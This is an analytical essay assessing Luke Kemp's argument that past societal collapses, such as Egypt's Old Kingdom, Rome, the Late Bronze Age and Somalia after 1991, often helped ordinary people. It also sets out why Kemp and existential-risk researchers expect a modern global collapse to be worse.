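# Luke Kemp's argument that past societal collapses often benefited ordinary people

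## What Kemp argues and how he came to it

Luke Kemp, an Australian researcher who studies the collapse of societies, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) and in several essays that the fall of past states and empires often reduced inequality and left ordinary people healthier and freer. But he argues that a collapse of today's interconnected, nuclear-armed world would probably be far worse than earlier ones.

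Kemp came to ancient history through diplomacy. According to *Humanity's Endgame* (2025), Henry Wismayer's profile in the magazine Noema, he attended the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit with a student delegation and later wrote a doctorate on how far global problems depend on the will of the United States. In 2018 he joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Researchers in existential risk study existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. For a longtermist, much depends on whether a collapsed society recovers and what sort of society it was.

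Kemp uses "societal collapse" to mean the relatively rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together. The end of a government alone is a state collapse. Past states lasted 326 years on average, by his count, and most of them ended without a societal collapse. Some of the gains he cites as evidence followed only a state collapse, as in Somalia in 1991.

Kemp uses the term "Goliath" instead of "civilization", whose Latin root implies restraint and good conduct. He thinks the word "civilization" flatters societies that relied on slavery and, in some places, human sacrifice. A Goliath is a set of dominance hierarchies, such as an empire, in which some people control others' labour and energy through authority and violence. He argues that Goliaths grow from three "fuels": resources that are easy to see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise;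 and land that is hard to leave.

### From a passing remark to a book

The idea first appears in Kemp's writing as an aside. In *Are We on the Road to Civilization Collapse?*, which BBC Future published in February 2019, Kemp looked at trends that had preceded earlier collapses, such as a changing climate and widening inequality, and found most of them getting worse. The essay was a warning, and CSER advertised it as one, but in one sentence Kemp remarks, without offering evidence, that collapse was for many people a "welcome reprieve from the oppression of early states".

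By early June of that year he had turned the remark into an argument in an Aeon essay, *Civilisational collapse has a bright past – but a dark future*. He used Egypt as an example and accused historians of seeing collapse through the eyes of its most privileged victims. He also claimed that the political collapse of Sumer, in ancient Mesopotamia, around 2000 BCE was the best thing that could have happened to its peasants, since it freed them from heavy taxes, long hours in the fields and slavery. The second half of the essay argues that nobody should expect the same today.

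A later BBC Future essay, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2024, reprinted by the Bangladesh Post in 2025), is again mostly about risk. Kemp and several colleagues had compiled the lifespans of 324 states between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE and found that a state's chance of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. Kemp added the caveat that such endings are "not necessarily bad things", since many of these states were grossly unequal and predatory. He makes the case that commoners gained in the two Aeon essays and the book, not in either BBC essay.

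Kemp makes the claim near the start of *Goliath's Curse*, published in July 2025, under the heading "A Blessing in Disguise". He hedges it more than the heading suggests. He writes that collapse has winners and losers, and that it can bring mass displacement, more violence, the end of long-distance trade and large-scale loss of life. He still thinks past collapses are relevant, because the modern world has more of what agrarian empires had, with more energy per person, denser cities, and states covering almost all habitable land.

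*The rewards of ruin*, a second Aeon essay published by late October 2025, gives the fullest list of reasons why people might have been better off. It also includes the condition on which the whole thesis rests, which Kemp calls the Somalia–Denmark rule: the more a state helps its citizens, and the more they rely on it, the worse its collapse is for them. Kemp does not want anyone to hasten a collapse, and told Wismayer that he is no "anarcho-primitivist".

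Much of Kemp's argument has precedents. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states had to use bondage to keep much of their population, and suggested that scholars might do some "praising" of collapse. Reading Scott overturned some of Kemp's assumptions. Kemp also draws on the archaeologist Guy Middleton's *Understanding Collapse* (2017) for the point that an average subject of the Akkadian Empire might not have noticed its fall, whatever poets later wrote about it. Joseph Tainter had earlier proposed that societies add layers of organisation to solve problems until each new layer returns less than the one before. If that is right, people who shed an expensive layer of government may save more than they lose. Kemp extends this work by covering hundreds of states rather than a few and by linking it to existential risk.

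### The 1 per cent view and the fall of Egypt's Old Kingdom

Kemp argues that surviving accounts describe collapse as a disaster, even if many people gained from it, because most texts and monuments come from elites or people working for them, and elites had the most to lose. He calls this the 1 per cent view of history. Until the printing press, scribes serving rulers and rich families did most of the writing. Farmers left few lasting traces. Even at the Roman Empire's height, around 90 per cent of its people lived on the land, yet archaeologists know most about a few palaces and city centres.

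His standard example is Egypt. The pharaohs of the Old Kingdom lost control of the country around 2181 BCE, and historians call the following century or so the First Intermediate Period. A famous inscription in the tomb of Ankhtifi, a provincial governor in the south, describes all of Upper Egypt dying of hunger during this period and people eating their own children. In his first Aeon essay, Kemp points out that Ankhtifi had a motive to exaggerate. He had only recently become governor, and the text celebrates what he did in the crisis, so a worse crisis made him look greater. He may even have gained from the collapse, because provincial governors took on power that the pharaoh had lost.

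The other famous source is the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a group of poems lamenting the same period. According to Kemp, the pharaoh's scribes wrote them later, under the Middle Kingdom (2040–1782 BCE), when a restored monarchy had good reason to make life without a pharaoh look dreadful. The scribes complain that men who could never have afforded a coffin now own tombs, that grain has become common property, and that magnates are doing forced labour. They dwell more on this reversal of fortunes than on war or starvation.

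Commoners' graves give a different picture from Ankhtifi's inscription. Kemp reports that non-elite tombs became more common and richer, and that ordinary families began to use grave goods and protective symbols that only the elite had used before. Egyptologists call this a "democratization of religion". Kemp accepts that there was probably a drought and more fighting, but he finds little evidence of mass death or cannibalism.

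I would rely mostly on the evidence from the graves, because Kemp treats the poems as propaganda when they describe famine but as confirmation when they describe the poor getting rich.

This can be defended, because a hostile witness's admission deserves attention. But a royal scribe might also have invented servants lording it over their masters to make disorder frightening. The graves are better evidence, but of a narrower change, since families can bury their dead more grandly without eating any better once a court loses its monopoly on certain symbols. The 1 per cent view also creates a problem for Kemp. If peasants left traces too faint for archaeologists to see how they lived, archaeologists could also miss how many of them died.

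### Why life might improve

In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp gives several causes for why commoners would have gained, which cannot be learned from graves alone. The simplest is that tax collection stopped. States often collected tax in grain, so when the collectors stopped coming, a farming family could eat the share it used to hand over. The family gained only as long as nobody else came for the grain. In Egypt, power passed to the provinces, so governors like Ankhtifi may well have gone on collecting.

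A state that wants grain also pushes farmers to grow it. Kemp argues that without that pressure, people often ate a more varied diet, with more animal protein and less starch. The added protein strengthens bones, and eating less starch reduces cavities. Osteoarchaeologists, who study ancient human bones and teeth, should be able to detect both effects, which is why skeletons matter so much to his case.

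The next cause is infection, which spread easily in early cities because people lived close to one another and to their animals. People who left for the countryside were exposed to fewer diseases. The reasoning is sound, but by Kemp's own figure only about a tenth of Rome's population lived in towns. Most people already lived in the countryside and could benefit only indirectly, from fewer epidemics reaching them.

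Kemp also points to a survivor effect. When a collapse shrinks the population, labour becomes scarcer and more valuable, so the surviving workers can bargain for better pay. His example is the Black Death, the mid-fourteenth-century plague that killed up to half of Europe's people. Wages and men's heights rose afterwards, but women's heights appear to have fallen. Kemp suggests that this is also a sign of better living, because better-fed girls began to menstruate earlier, which slows growth. That may be true, but taller men and shorter women then both count as gains, so the explanation can't support his argument without separate evidence about the age of first menstruation.

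The Black Death was not a societal collapse either, since Europe's kingdoms survived it. It shows that scarce labour can raise living standards without a collapse. But labour became scarce because so many people died, and a comparison of average living standards before and after the plague leaves them out.

Kemp partly answers this by arguing that scholars overstate the deaths in ancient collapses, because centuries later, people who moved away can look much like people who died. Syria's civil war killed around 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million, roughly twenty times as many. But this answer also weakens his argument, because migrants make labour scarcer in the place they leave and more plentiful in the place they reach. The more of the missing population that moved rather than died, the less the survivor effect can have raised wages across a whole region.

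### Measuring how much elites took

The last cause is the levelling of wealth, which Kemp calls the most reliable effect of collapse. To show how unequal premodern societies were, he cites *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011), a review of 28 such societies in which inequality averaged more than three-quarters of the theoretical maximum.

Income inequality is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. No society could reach 100, because everyone else would starve. So Milanovic and his co-authors asked how high the Gini could go if the elite took everything beyond what everyone else needed to survive. They imagine 100 people who each need 10 units to live. If total income is 1,050, then 99 people get 990, the last person gets 60, and the Gini is only 4.7. If total income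 grows to 2,000, that one person can take 1,010, and the Gini rises to 49.5.

For a very small elite the maximum comes down to a short formula:

G* = (α − 1) / α

Here α is average income as a multiple of subsistence, and G* is the highest possible Gini as a fraction of 1. At α = 2 the maximum is 0.5, or 50 on the usual scale. These maxima, plotted against income, form the "inequality possibility frontier". Dividing a society's actual Gini by its maximum gives the "extraction ratio", the figure that Kemp cites. A Gini of 40 means a ratio of 80 per cent in a society at twice subsistence. The same Gini means a ratio of about 42 per cent in a society at twenty times subsistence, where the maximum is 95. A poor empire can therefore have a Gini no higher than a modern country's while its rulers take nearly all the income above subsistence.

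The underlying data are rough. For 18 of the 28 societies, Milanovic and colleagues relied on social tables, which are contemporary or later estimates of how many people belonged to each class and what they earned. Gregory King's table for England and Wales in 1688, for example, has 31 classes, from vagrants to lords. King did not record income differences within each class, but Milanovic and colleagues estimate that including them would change most of the results very little. Many of the societies lie close to the frontier, as Our World in Data notes in *How unequal were pre-industrial societies* (2025), but Holland and England moved away from it during their early development. The Milanovic study measures income, whereas Kemp writes about wealth.

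A larger difficulty is that these figures cover standing societies, from first-century Rome to British India in 1947. They measure how much elites took, not who got it after a collapse. If total income in the 100-person example falls from 2,000 to 1,050 units, the Gini drops from 49.5 to 4.7, but the 99 poor people still have 10 units each. Levelling helps commoners only if they keep some of what the elite used to take.

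Whether they can keep it depends partly on force. In *Towards an Explanation of Inequality in Premodern Societies*, Milanovic (2018) extended the work to 41 social tables and found that elites extracted more in colonies and less in densely populated countries. The finding on density is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the survivor effect, in which fewer workers always means better terms. It fits fairly well with Scott's account of early states, in which rulers had good reason to tie people down where labour was scarce. On that reading, workers gain from scarcity when nobody is strong enough to stop them leaving, and a collapse that breaks the state's power to coerce could help them more than population loss alone.

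## Rome, the Late Bronze Age and Somalia: how well the cases hold up

If commoners ate better and fell ill less often once a state had gone, they should have grown taller. For evidence of this, Kemp relies most on bones from the Roman Empire. In *The rewards of ruin* he writes that people in Italy were growing taller before Rome's rise, that this growth slowed sharply under the empire, and that after it fell Europeans grew taller again and had fewer cavities and bone lesions. He says Romans were 8 cm shorter than they might have been if the earlier growth had continued.

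### Measuring Roman height

A person's height depends partly on genes and partly on conditions in childhood. Children who eat too little grow less, and so do children who are often ill, because infection uses up nutrients or stops the gut from absorbing them. Average height is therefore a rough guide to how a population's children lived, but historians can't tell from height alone whether short adults had been hungry or ill as children.

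Archaeologists seldom find a skeleton complete enough to measure from head to heel, so they usually estimate height from a thigh bone or another long bone, using an equation fitted to modern people. The estimate will be wrong if Romans had different proportions. Giannecchini and Moggi-Cecchi (2008), in *Stature in Archeological Samples From Central Italy*, tested seven methods by checking how closely the heights calculated from one person's arm and leg bones agreed. They chose a formula from 1899 and applied it to 1,021 skeletons. People were shorter in the Roman period than in the Iron Age, and taller again in the Middle Ages. But the medieval group runs to the fifteenth century, so the study does not establish a link between the recovery and Rome's fall.

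Giannecchini and Moggi-Cecchi compared the heights of real people, and the fall they measured is better evidence for Kemp than the 8 cm figure. That figure compares Romans' heights with those Italians would have reached if heights had kept rising at the old rate. If heights rose by 1 cm a century and then stayed flat for eight centuries, the same method would give a shortfall of 8 cm, although nobody had become shorter. The figure is also larger than the 6.4 cm by which, on Kemp's own numbers, the kings of Mycenaean Greece were taller than their subjects.

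The largest dataset is in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019), for which Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk collected bone measurements from more than 10,000 adults born between 500 BCE and 750 CE. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that extracts what several measurements have in common, to give each period a score that rises and falls with bone length but cannot be converted into centimetres. They did not estimate heights because two of them had found, in *The relation between stature and long bone length in the Roman Empire* (2013), that Roman thigh bones were not in the proportion to other long bones that the popular height equations assume.

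The scores were falling by the second century BCE and reached their lowest point in the second half of the first century CE. They then recovered, slowly at first and much faster from the fifth century, when the Western Empire fell. This broadly supports Kemp, but the recovery began about three centuries before the empire fell, so the fall can't have started it.

The result also calls for caution because a graph Jongman published in 2007, based on a much smaller sample, showed thigh bones shortening drastically in the fifth century. The historian Bret Devereaux used that graph in *Collections* (2022), a series on his blog ACOUP, to argue that nutrition collapsed along with the empire. He later added a note that the larger dataset points the other way. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Scimex, in *Milanese people have stayed the same height for millennia*, reported that the average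 height of more than 500 skeletons from Milan did not change significantly between Roman times and the twentieth century. Jongman and colleagues acknowledge that immigrants from the continent may account for some of the later rise in Britain.

Devereaux still objects that the sample may leave out the rich. Many Romans cremated their dead from the third century BCE to around the middle of the first century CE, and those of higher status may have done so more often. Cremation leaves no long bones to measure. Devereaux thinks this might confound the entire dataset, but Jongman and colleagues doubt that it could explain the whole trend.

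Some arithmetic supports Jongman. If the missing elite made up 5 per cent of the population and stood 6 cm taller than everyone else, leaving them out would lower the average by only 0.3 cm. To lower it by 2 cm, a third of the population would have to be missing. Cremation had also gone out of fashion long before the fifth century, so it can't easily explain the fastest part of the rise, unless later cemeteries contain too many rich people.

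### Taller but poorer

Even if people did grow taller after Rome fell, Kemp may be wrong to attribute this to untaxed grain and more meat. Jongman and colleagues found that diets worsened after the empire. Under the empire, farm animals were larger, perhaps with double the meat, and animal bones are more common at sites from that period. People in the north-western provinces began eating a much wider range of fruit and vegetables after the Roman conquest, and stopped soon after the empire ended. In Egypt, family incomes rose from about two to about four times subsistence between the start of the first century CE and the plague of 165, and then declined.

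Jongman and colleagues conclude that becoming wealthier made Romans less healthy. People lived more densely than before or after, and infections spread from city to city along the roads and shipping lanes that carried grain. Malaria and intestinal worms were common, and many houses had the toilet in the kitchen. These findings weaken the tax explanation but strengthen another of Kemp's causes, because a farmer in a crowded, well-connected countryside could catch a city's diseases without living there.

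Food may still have played some part. The Guardian article *Cows are key to 2,500 years of human progress* reports a study of almost 20,000 skeletons that links height to milk and suggests that dense settlement and the army's need for food may have worsened Roman nutrition. Feeding an army is the kind of extraction Kemp has in mind.

Devereaux argues more broadly that ordinary people became poorer after Rome fell. He draws on *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) by the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins. Porreca's *Resource Depletion, Despotism and the End of Empires* describes the book as a critique of scholars who see the period as one of gradual change. Under Rome, potters at a single site in southern France sold tableware as far away as Scotland and Libya, and people well below the elite could buy imported pottery. After the fall there was much less of it, and tiled roofs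 gave way to perishable materials such as wood or thatch. The average height of cows rose from 115.5 cm to 120 cm under Rome, then fell to 112 cm. Devereaux infers that farmers who underfed such valuable animals were probably short of food themselves.

His explanation directly challenges the survivor effect. Roman peace, a common currency and cheap sea transport let regions specialise in what they grew best. When that market broke up, farmers went back to growing a little of everything, and the same land fed fewer people. Survivors of the Black Death could abandon the poorest land and farm the best. People also had more land each after Rome fell, but they had lost the trade that made their work productive.

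Counts of animal bones and shipwrecks are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure totals, which would fall with the population even if each person's share stayed the same. Jongman and colleagues divided pottery finds by estimated population in one small area, around Nettuno in Italy, and still found a rise and a fall. The change in cattle size is harder to dismiss, because an animal's size doesn't depend on how many sites archaeologists find.

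The Roman case is better evidence that collapse improved health than that it raised living standards. *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, Book and Sword's reply to Devereaux, also separates the two, arguing that health went badly wrong under Rome while people acquired unprecedented amounts of goods. Survivors of the fall were probably taller and less often ill, but they had worse houses, fewer goods and quite possibly less meat.

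### The Late Bronze Age

Over roughly a century from about 1200 BCE, the palace states of Mycenaean Greece collapsed, the Hittite Empire broke up and Egypt's pharaohs lost power. Kemp reports that Mycenaean kings had averaged 172.5 cm in height and their peasants 166.1 cm. He writes that after the collapse, men's heights began to rise across the Eastern Mediterranean, and women's heights, which had already been rising slowly, rose faster.

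The gap between kings and peasants is good evidence that the palaces fed some people better than others, but it isn't evidence of what happened after the palaces were gone. Kemp's only evidence for that is the later rise in height, but the essay gives no figure for it, and in women it began before the collapse. He also counts taller women as a sign of better living here but counts shorter women as one after the Black Death, so women's height can't serve as a test.

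Kemp describes two waves of violence in the Near East, citing a study of 3,539 skeletons. One came when the first states formed, and the other when the Bronze Age empires fell and new states took their place. He concludes that the violence of collapse comes mainly from small groups of armed men trying to build the next empire.

In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (2023), Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak looked for weapon wounds and for skull injuries above the line of a hat brim, where blows tend to land and accidental falls usually don't. They found such injuries in 323 people, or 9.1 per cent of those examined. Violence peaked between 4500 and 3300 BCE, as cities and proto-states appeared, as Kemp reports. He leaves out that it then fell for well over a thousand years as states matured.

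In Baten and colleagues' main regression, the coefficient for the Middle Bronze Age is −1.815 on a logarithmic scale. This means violence fell by more than four-fifths (e^−1.815 is roughly 0.16), not by about 6 per cent as the paper states. They suggest that law codes, courts and trade made people less violent, but do not claim to have shown it. The finding partly weakens Kemp's argument because, although building a state was bloody, living under an established one seems to have been safer than what came before it.

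The second wave is much less certain. Only 65 of the skeletons date from the Late Bronze Age, and Baten and colleagues urge caution about them. They end that period at 1200 BCE, so most of these people probably died before the collapse, while states were still functioning. The next group, from 1200 to 400 BCE, combines the collapse with the Assyrian Empire's conquests and deportations. The difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, and none of the skeletons come from Greece. The study can't isolate the violence of this collapse or attribute it to empire-builders or anyone else.

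### Death or migration

Estimates of population loss in the Late Bronze Age run up to 75 per cent in Babylonia and from 40 to 60 per cent in Greece. Kemp doubts that so many people died. Researchers usually infer ancient populations from the number of dated artefacts or from a sudden loss of genetic diversity, but artefact numbers and genetic diversity can also fall when people leave. Written records can mislead too, because a failing state stops counting its people. A widely quoted toll of 36 million for China's An Lushan Rebellion (755–763 CE) rested on such a gap in the census, and the researcher who compiled it later cut it to 13 million.

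These are good reasons to distrust the death tolls, but they don't establish how many people moved. For that, Kemp relies on a comparison with Syria's civil war, but many of the Syrians who left reached countries with working governments and imported food, and aid agencies helped them. Refugees from Mycenaean Greece would have found several neighbouring states breaking up too, during what may have been a 300-year drought. Migration within a region also can't reduce its total population, so if Greece and Babylonia both emptied, the migrants should turn up somewhere else.

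Rome shrank from about a million people to about 30,000, and Kemp suggests that many left when the free grain stopped. Archaeologists can partly check whether they went to farm, because rural settlements should then have multiplied. In most of the western empire they became fewer, often by half or more, and Devereaux cites a survey near Rome in which three-quarters disappeared. Post-Roman farmers built in wood and used less pottery, so archaeologists surely miss some of their villages. Devereaux accepts this but thinks the decline is too steep and consistent for missed villages to explain it.

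Populations may also have declined without mass death or flight. A population that halves in a century shrinks by only about 0.7 per cent a year, and slightly fewer births and slightly more infant deaths would be enough to cause that. Studies of adult skeletons, like the Roman one, would miss those infant deaths.

### Somalia after 1991

At least some statistics exist for Somalia, though the country had no office to collect them. The dictator Siad Barre fell in January 1991 and no central government replaced him. Kemp writes that almost every quality-of-life indicator then improved, and by significantly more than in Somalia's "intact, stable neighbours".

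Kemp's figures for Somalia match those of the economist Peter Leeson. *Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) compared 18 indicators from the last years of Barre's rule (1985–1990) with the most recent figures available, mostly from 2000 to 2005, and found that 14 had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to 48.5 years, and the share of people within reach of a health facility rose from 28 to 54.8 per cent. Access to clean water had not changed, while adult literacy and school enrolment had fallen. Leeson left income per person undecided because he thought the official figures for the Barre years were inflated.

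Kemp quoted three of the results to Wismayer from memory, saying that maternal mortality fell by 30 per cent, "mortality" by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent. The first figure is right, since maternal deaths fell from 1,600 to 1,100 per 100,000 births, or 31 per cent. The second is right for infant mortality, which fell from 152 to 115 per 1,000 births, but not for mortality in general. Extreme poverty fell from 60 to 43.2 per cent of the population, a drop of about 17 percentage points, or 28 per cent, so Kemp understated the improvement.

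The comparison with Somalia's neighbours holds up less well. The table gives Leeson's calculations of the percentage changes between about 1990 and 2005, with a plus sign for an improvement.

| | Somalia | Ethiopia | Kenya | Djibouti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | +5.4 | +9 | −15.6 | −15.4 |
| Infant mortality | +24.4 | +28.5 | +7.4 | +16 |
| Access to sanitation | +44.4 | +333.3 | +7.5 | +3.8 |
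| Access to clean water | 0 | −4.3 | +35.6 | +1.4 |
| Telephone lines | +1,150 | no figure | +28.6 | +40 |

Somalia mostly did better than Kenya and Djibouti, although AIDS accounts for much of Kenya's lost life expectancy. Ethiopia did better than Somalia on three of the four measures for which both have figures. Ethiopia's dictatorship also fell in 1991, but a new government took over there. A comparison with one country is weak evidence, but it suggests that Somalis may have gained more from losing Barre than from having no state. In *Somalia after state collapse*, Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh found that Somalia's economic performance improved relative to other African countries, but that doesn't settle which change helped more either.

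Leeson's starting point also makes statelessness look better, because he compares it with the last and worst years of a predatory state. Civil war had broken out in northern Somalia in 1988, and by the end of the decade the government was spending less than 1 per cent of GDP on economic and social services.

Leeson's comparison of Somalia before and after the state's collapse leaves out the worst of the civil war, in 1991 and 1992, as he acknowledges. War and drought killed about 300,000 people in the year after Barre's fall. The later drop in infant mortality saves about 37 infants per 1,000 births. At that rate, it would take some eight million births, or roughly two decades' worth in a country of Somalia's size, to save as many lives as were lost in that one year.

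Some of the numbers are doubtful. The share of babies born underweight supposedly fell from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, far below the rate in any rich country. The national averages also include Somaliland and Puntland, two northern regions that set up their own weak governments. Somaliland had much better access to water and sanitation than Somalia as a whole, but higher maternal mortality.

Foreign aid doesn't easily explain the improvement, because it fell from 58 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 9 per cent by 2001, although a United Nations mission did bring in large amounts of relief in 1993 and 1994. Money sent home by Somalis abroad is a more serious rival explanation. Leeson replies that Barre's government had outlawed the main channel for sending it, so the growth in remittances was itself a result of the collapse. He may well be right, but the people sending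 the money earned it in countries whose states and economies still worked, and a collapse that reached those countries too would have cut it off.

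## Collapse today, and the reply from existential-risk researchers

While Somalia had no government, the rest of the world went on trading, lending and paying wages. Kemp doubts the next great collapse would be so contained. In his first Aeon essay, he gives four reasons why it would probably be worse than past collapses: people depend more on the state, few could live off the land, governments own weapons of mass destruction, and tightly linked networks spread failures.

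### Kemp's four reasons

Kemp's example of dependence is the blackout that hit New York in July 1977. Arson and looting broke out, 550 police officers were injured, and the police arrested 4,500 looters. He writes that most New Yorkers in 1877 would hardly have noticed a loss of electricity.

The blackout is a weak example. Kemp himself partly blames the economic downturn of the 1970s, and New York stayed mostly calm when it lost power in 1965 and 2003. The example also fits badly with his later view that most people respond to disasters with altruism and that mass panic is largely a myth.

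Moving to the land, which Kemp thinks made many Romans healthier, is not an option for most people now. In *Goliath's Curse*, he notes that wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and that more than half of humanity has lived in cities since 2007 or 2008. If everyone in the Roman Empire's towns had fled to the countryside, there would have been one newcomer for every nine rural people, compared with more than one for every rural person today.

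Those who did move might not know how to survive there. Kemp argues that a hunter-gatherer could carry most of the knowledge needed to survive, while people in industrial societies don't know how a zip works. Groups and institutions hold the knowledge instead, and it may be lost if they break up. This is less true in some places, because hundreds of millions of people still farm, many of them with few machines. They could teach others if they had land and seed to spare. Rebuilding a fertiliser plant or a power grid would be much harder.

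The third reason is weapons. The Soviet Union left behind 39,000 nuclear weapons and about 1,500 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Kemp cites leaked diplomatic cables suggesting that Egypt received offers of cheap nuclear material and scientists, and he suspects that Russian scientists helped North Korea build its bomb. But nobody used the Soviet weapons, partly because the United States paid to secure and dismantle many of them. In a global collapse, there might be no government left to do that.

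Weapons can also cause a collapse, which makes it hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the collapse itself. If a nuclear war destroyed several governments, most of the deaths would come from the explosions and failed harvests, though the loss of government would add to them. A collapse that began with a debt crisis might kill far fewer people. Part of Kemp's case is therefore about worse triggers, and gives little evidence about how people would fare without a state.

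The last reason is that the world is more connected. Kemp cites a 2010 mathematical study in *Nature*, which found that interdependent networks are more prone to random failure than isolated ones. Financial links seem to absorb losses up to a point and spread them after that. Manheim similarly argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility could itself be a source of existential risk.

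Links between countries also help. A country whose harvest fails can usually import food, which a Bronze Age palace could do only on a small scale. These links probably make the collapse of a single country rarer but increase the danger of everything failing together. Kemp accepts both points.

### The Somalia–Denmark rule

Under the Somalia–Denmark rule, Kemp expects a collapse to hurt people more when their state helps them and they rely on it. Somalis lost a government that robbed and killed them, whereas Danes would lose hospitals, pensions, schools and courts.

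Somalia gives some support to the rule. Kemp attributes the falls in literacy and school enrolment there mainly to Western donors withdrawing education funding. So even under a government as bad as Barre's, Somalis had depended on organised help from outside the family and clan, and they lost most where they had depended on it.

People can depend on a state that oppresses them, so its collapse can still hurt them. Kemp's first essay mentions two possible cases. Iraq suffered 100,000 deaths in the year and a half after the 2003 invasion, and the slave trade returned to Libya after its government fell in 2011. Both countries had brutal dictators, but many Iraqis lived on government food rations, and Libya's government paid much of the country's workforce out of oil money. This dependence can explain why the collapses went badly, although foreign military intervention in both countries may explain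 it just as well.

Kemp's rule may fit any outcome, because he gives no way of measuring how much a state helps people or how far they rely on it. If a collapse goes badly, one can always say afterwards that people must have depended on the state more than they seemed to. To test the rule, researchers would have to score states on both before looking at what happened when they fell.

The rule also needs to cover things that a state makes possible but doesn't provide. Few Roman farmers got anything directly from the emperor, but many bought pots and roof tiles through a market that depended on Roman peace and money. If that counts as reliance, more of the ancient cases resemble Denmark more closely.

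### What longtermists had already said

The best-known longtermist writing on collapse predates *Goliath's Curse*, so it does not address the book. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if humanity can never recover. By this test, a disaster that killed billions and set the world back by centuries would be terrible but not existential. Ord also points out that the Black Death killed a large share of Europeans without ending European civilization. Kemp uses the same plague to show that survivors can gain.

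Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, asked in 2020 whether a collapse could lead directly to extinction. She considered three scenarios. In the mildest, half the world's people die but buildings and machines survive. In the next, 90 per cent die, infrastructure is heavily damaged and the climate changes severely, as after a nuclear war. In the worst, 99.99 per cent die, leaving roughly 800,000 people. She judged extinction very unlikely even then, because survivors would be scattered among many groups and could live on stored food and other supplies while they learned to produce their own.

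Recovering from a collapse would be harder than surviving one. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably rebuild even after losing 99 per cent of its people, partly because farming began independently in several parts of the world and so can't depend on a single lucky accident. Industry is more worrying, since the Industrial Revolution happened only once. MacAskill's main concern is that people have already burned much of the easily dug coal that a society starting again might need. *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, 80,000 Hours' compilation of interviews with 13 experts, covers how a small population could rebuild and what might stop it.

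*Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), a chapter by Haydn Belfield, who worked with Kemp at CSER, also considers how a collapse might become an existential catastrophe. Belfield and Simon Beard had earlier suggested, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, that researchers should reconsider whether climate change is an existential threat. People in the field don't all draw the line where Ord does. The podcast describes CSER as studying risks of extinction or civilizational collapse, without requiring that the collapse be permanent.

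None of these writers held that every collapse is the kind of catastrophe that matters most to them. If anything, Ord, Rodriguez and MacAskill are more hopeful than Kemp about what would follow a modern one. Kemp wrote in 2019 that it was "not clear that we could pick up the pieces" if industrial society fell, whereas MacAskill thinks people probably could. They disagree more deeply about how much would be lost if nobody recovered.

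### Replies to the book

Florian Jehn, who studies global catastrophes, responded to Kemp in an August 2025 review. He accepts Kemp's history, including the claim that most people's height and health improved after the Bronze Age collapses, but concludes that a collapse today probably would not make things better.

Jehn's reasons overlap with Kemp's, but he explains better why the danger is global. When a modern state fails, other states usually support it, often for profit, so only a shock to the whole system is likely to cause a lasting collapse. The system has few reserves to absorb such a shock. Many factories hold less than a month's supply of critical parts, and the 2011 floods in Thailand closed factories on several continents. Jehn doubts that a complex economy can simply return to an earlier stage when it becomes too hard to run.

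Jehn adds a warning that follows from Kemp's own account. If the worst violence in history came when empires rose, then a collapse is dangerous partly because somebody will try to build the next empire, possibly with modern weapons. Ancient skeletons provide only thin evidence of this pattern around the fall of the Bronze Age empires, but the warning doesn't depend on it. Jehn and Kemp hardly disagree about whether to welcome a collapse today, since both would rather get the equality without it, through redistribution and citizens' assemblies.

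Smaje (2026), who writes about small-scale farming and is outside the field, replies more sharply in *Remember David*. He praises Kemp for taking the danger of a global collapse seriously and agrees that it is growing, but thinks Kemp goes too far in treating kings as mere robbers. He also warns against "regress narratives", which replace the old story of progress with one in which early foragers lived in almost perfect peace, health and equality.

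If Smaje is right about kings, some of Kemp's ancient states may have given their subjects more than Kemp allows, and by the Somalia–Denmark rule their fall would have done more harm. Smaje also disputes Kemp's view that grain helps states grow because it is easy to tax. He replies that rulers have long managed with land and head taxes, and that growing potatoes did not keep the state out of nineteenth-century Ireland. He thinks states grow out of the dense populations that high-yielding crops can feed. Survivors of a modern collapse would need such crops, so on his account they might not stay free of rulers for long.

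### Counting the gains and losses

A hypothetical example helps show how Kemp's history bears on longtermist reasoning. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 10, for a total of 1,000. A collapse kills 20 of them and raises the welfare of the other 80 to 12. Each survivor is 20 per cent better off, but total welfare has fallen to 960.

To make up for the deaths of a fifth of the population, the survivors' average welfare would have to rise by 25 per cent, from 10 to 12.5. In general, if a collapse kills a fraction d of the population, the survivors' average welfare must rise by d / (1 − d) to keep total welfare the same. If half the population died, it would have to double.

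Average welfare, however, has risen from 10 to 12, and average height can rise in the same way. A graph of skeletons' heights could therefore show a clear improvement while total welfare was falling. In a September 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp readily agreed with the host that the taller and healthier people after Rome's fall were the ones who hadn't died.

Kemp could defend the collapse in this example by arguing that fewer people died. If only 10 of the 100 had died and the rest still reached 12, the total would be 1,080. This is why his argument that migrants get mistaken for the dead matters so much. He could also argue that the gain lasted. Once the population had grown back to 100, with each person still at 12, the total would be 1,200, and a single generation of this would more than make up for the loss of 40. But a growing population makes labour plentiful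 again, so a gain that came from scarcity would tend to fade.

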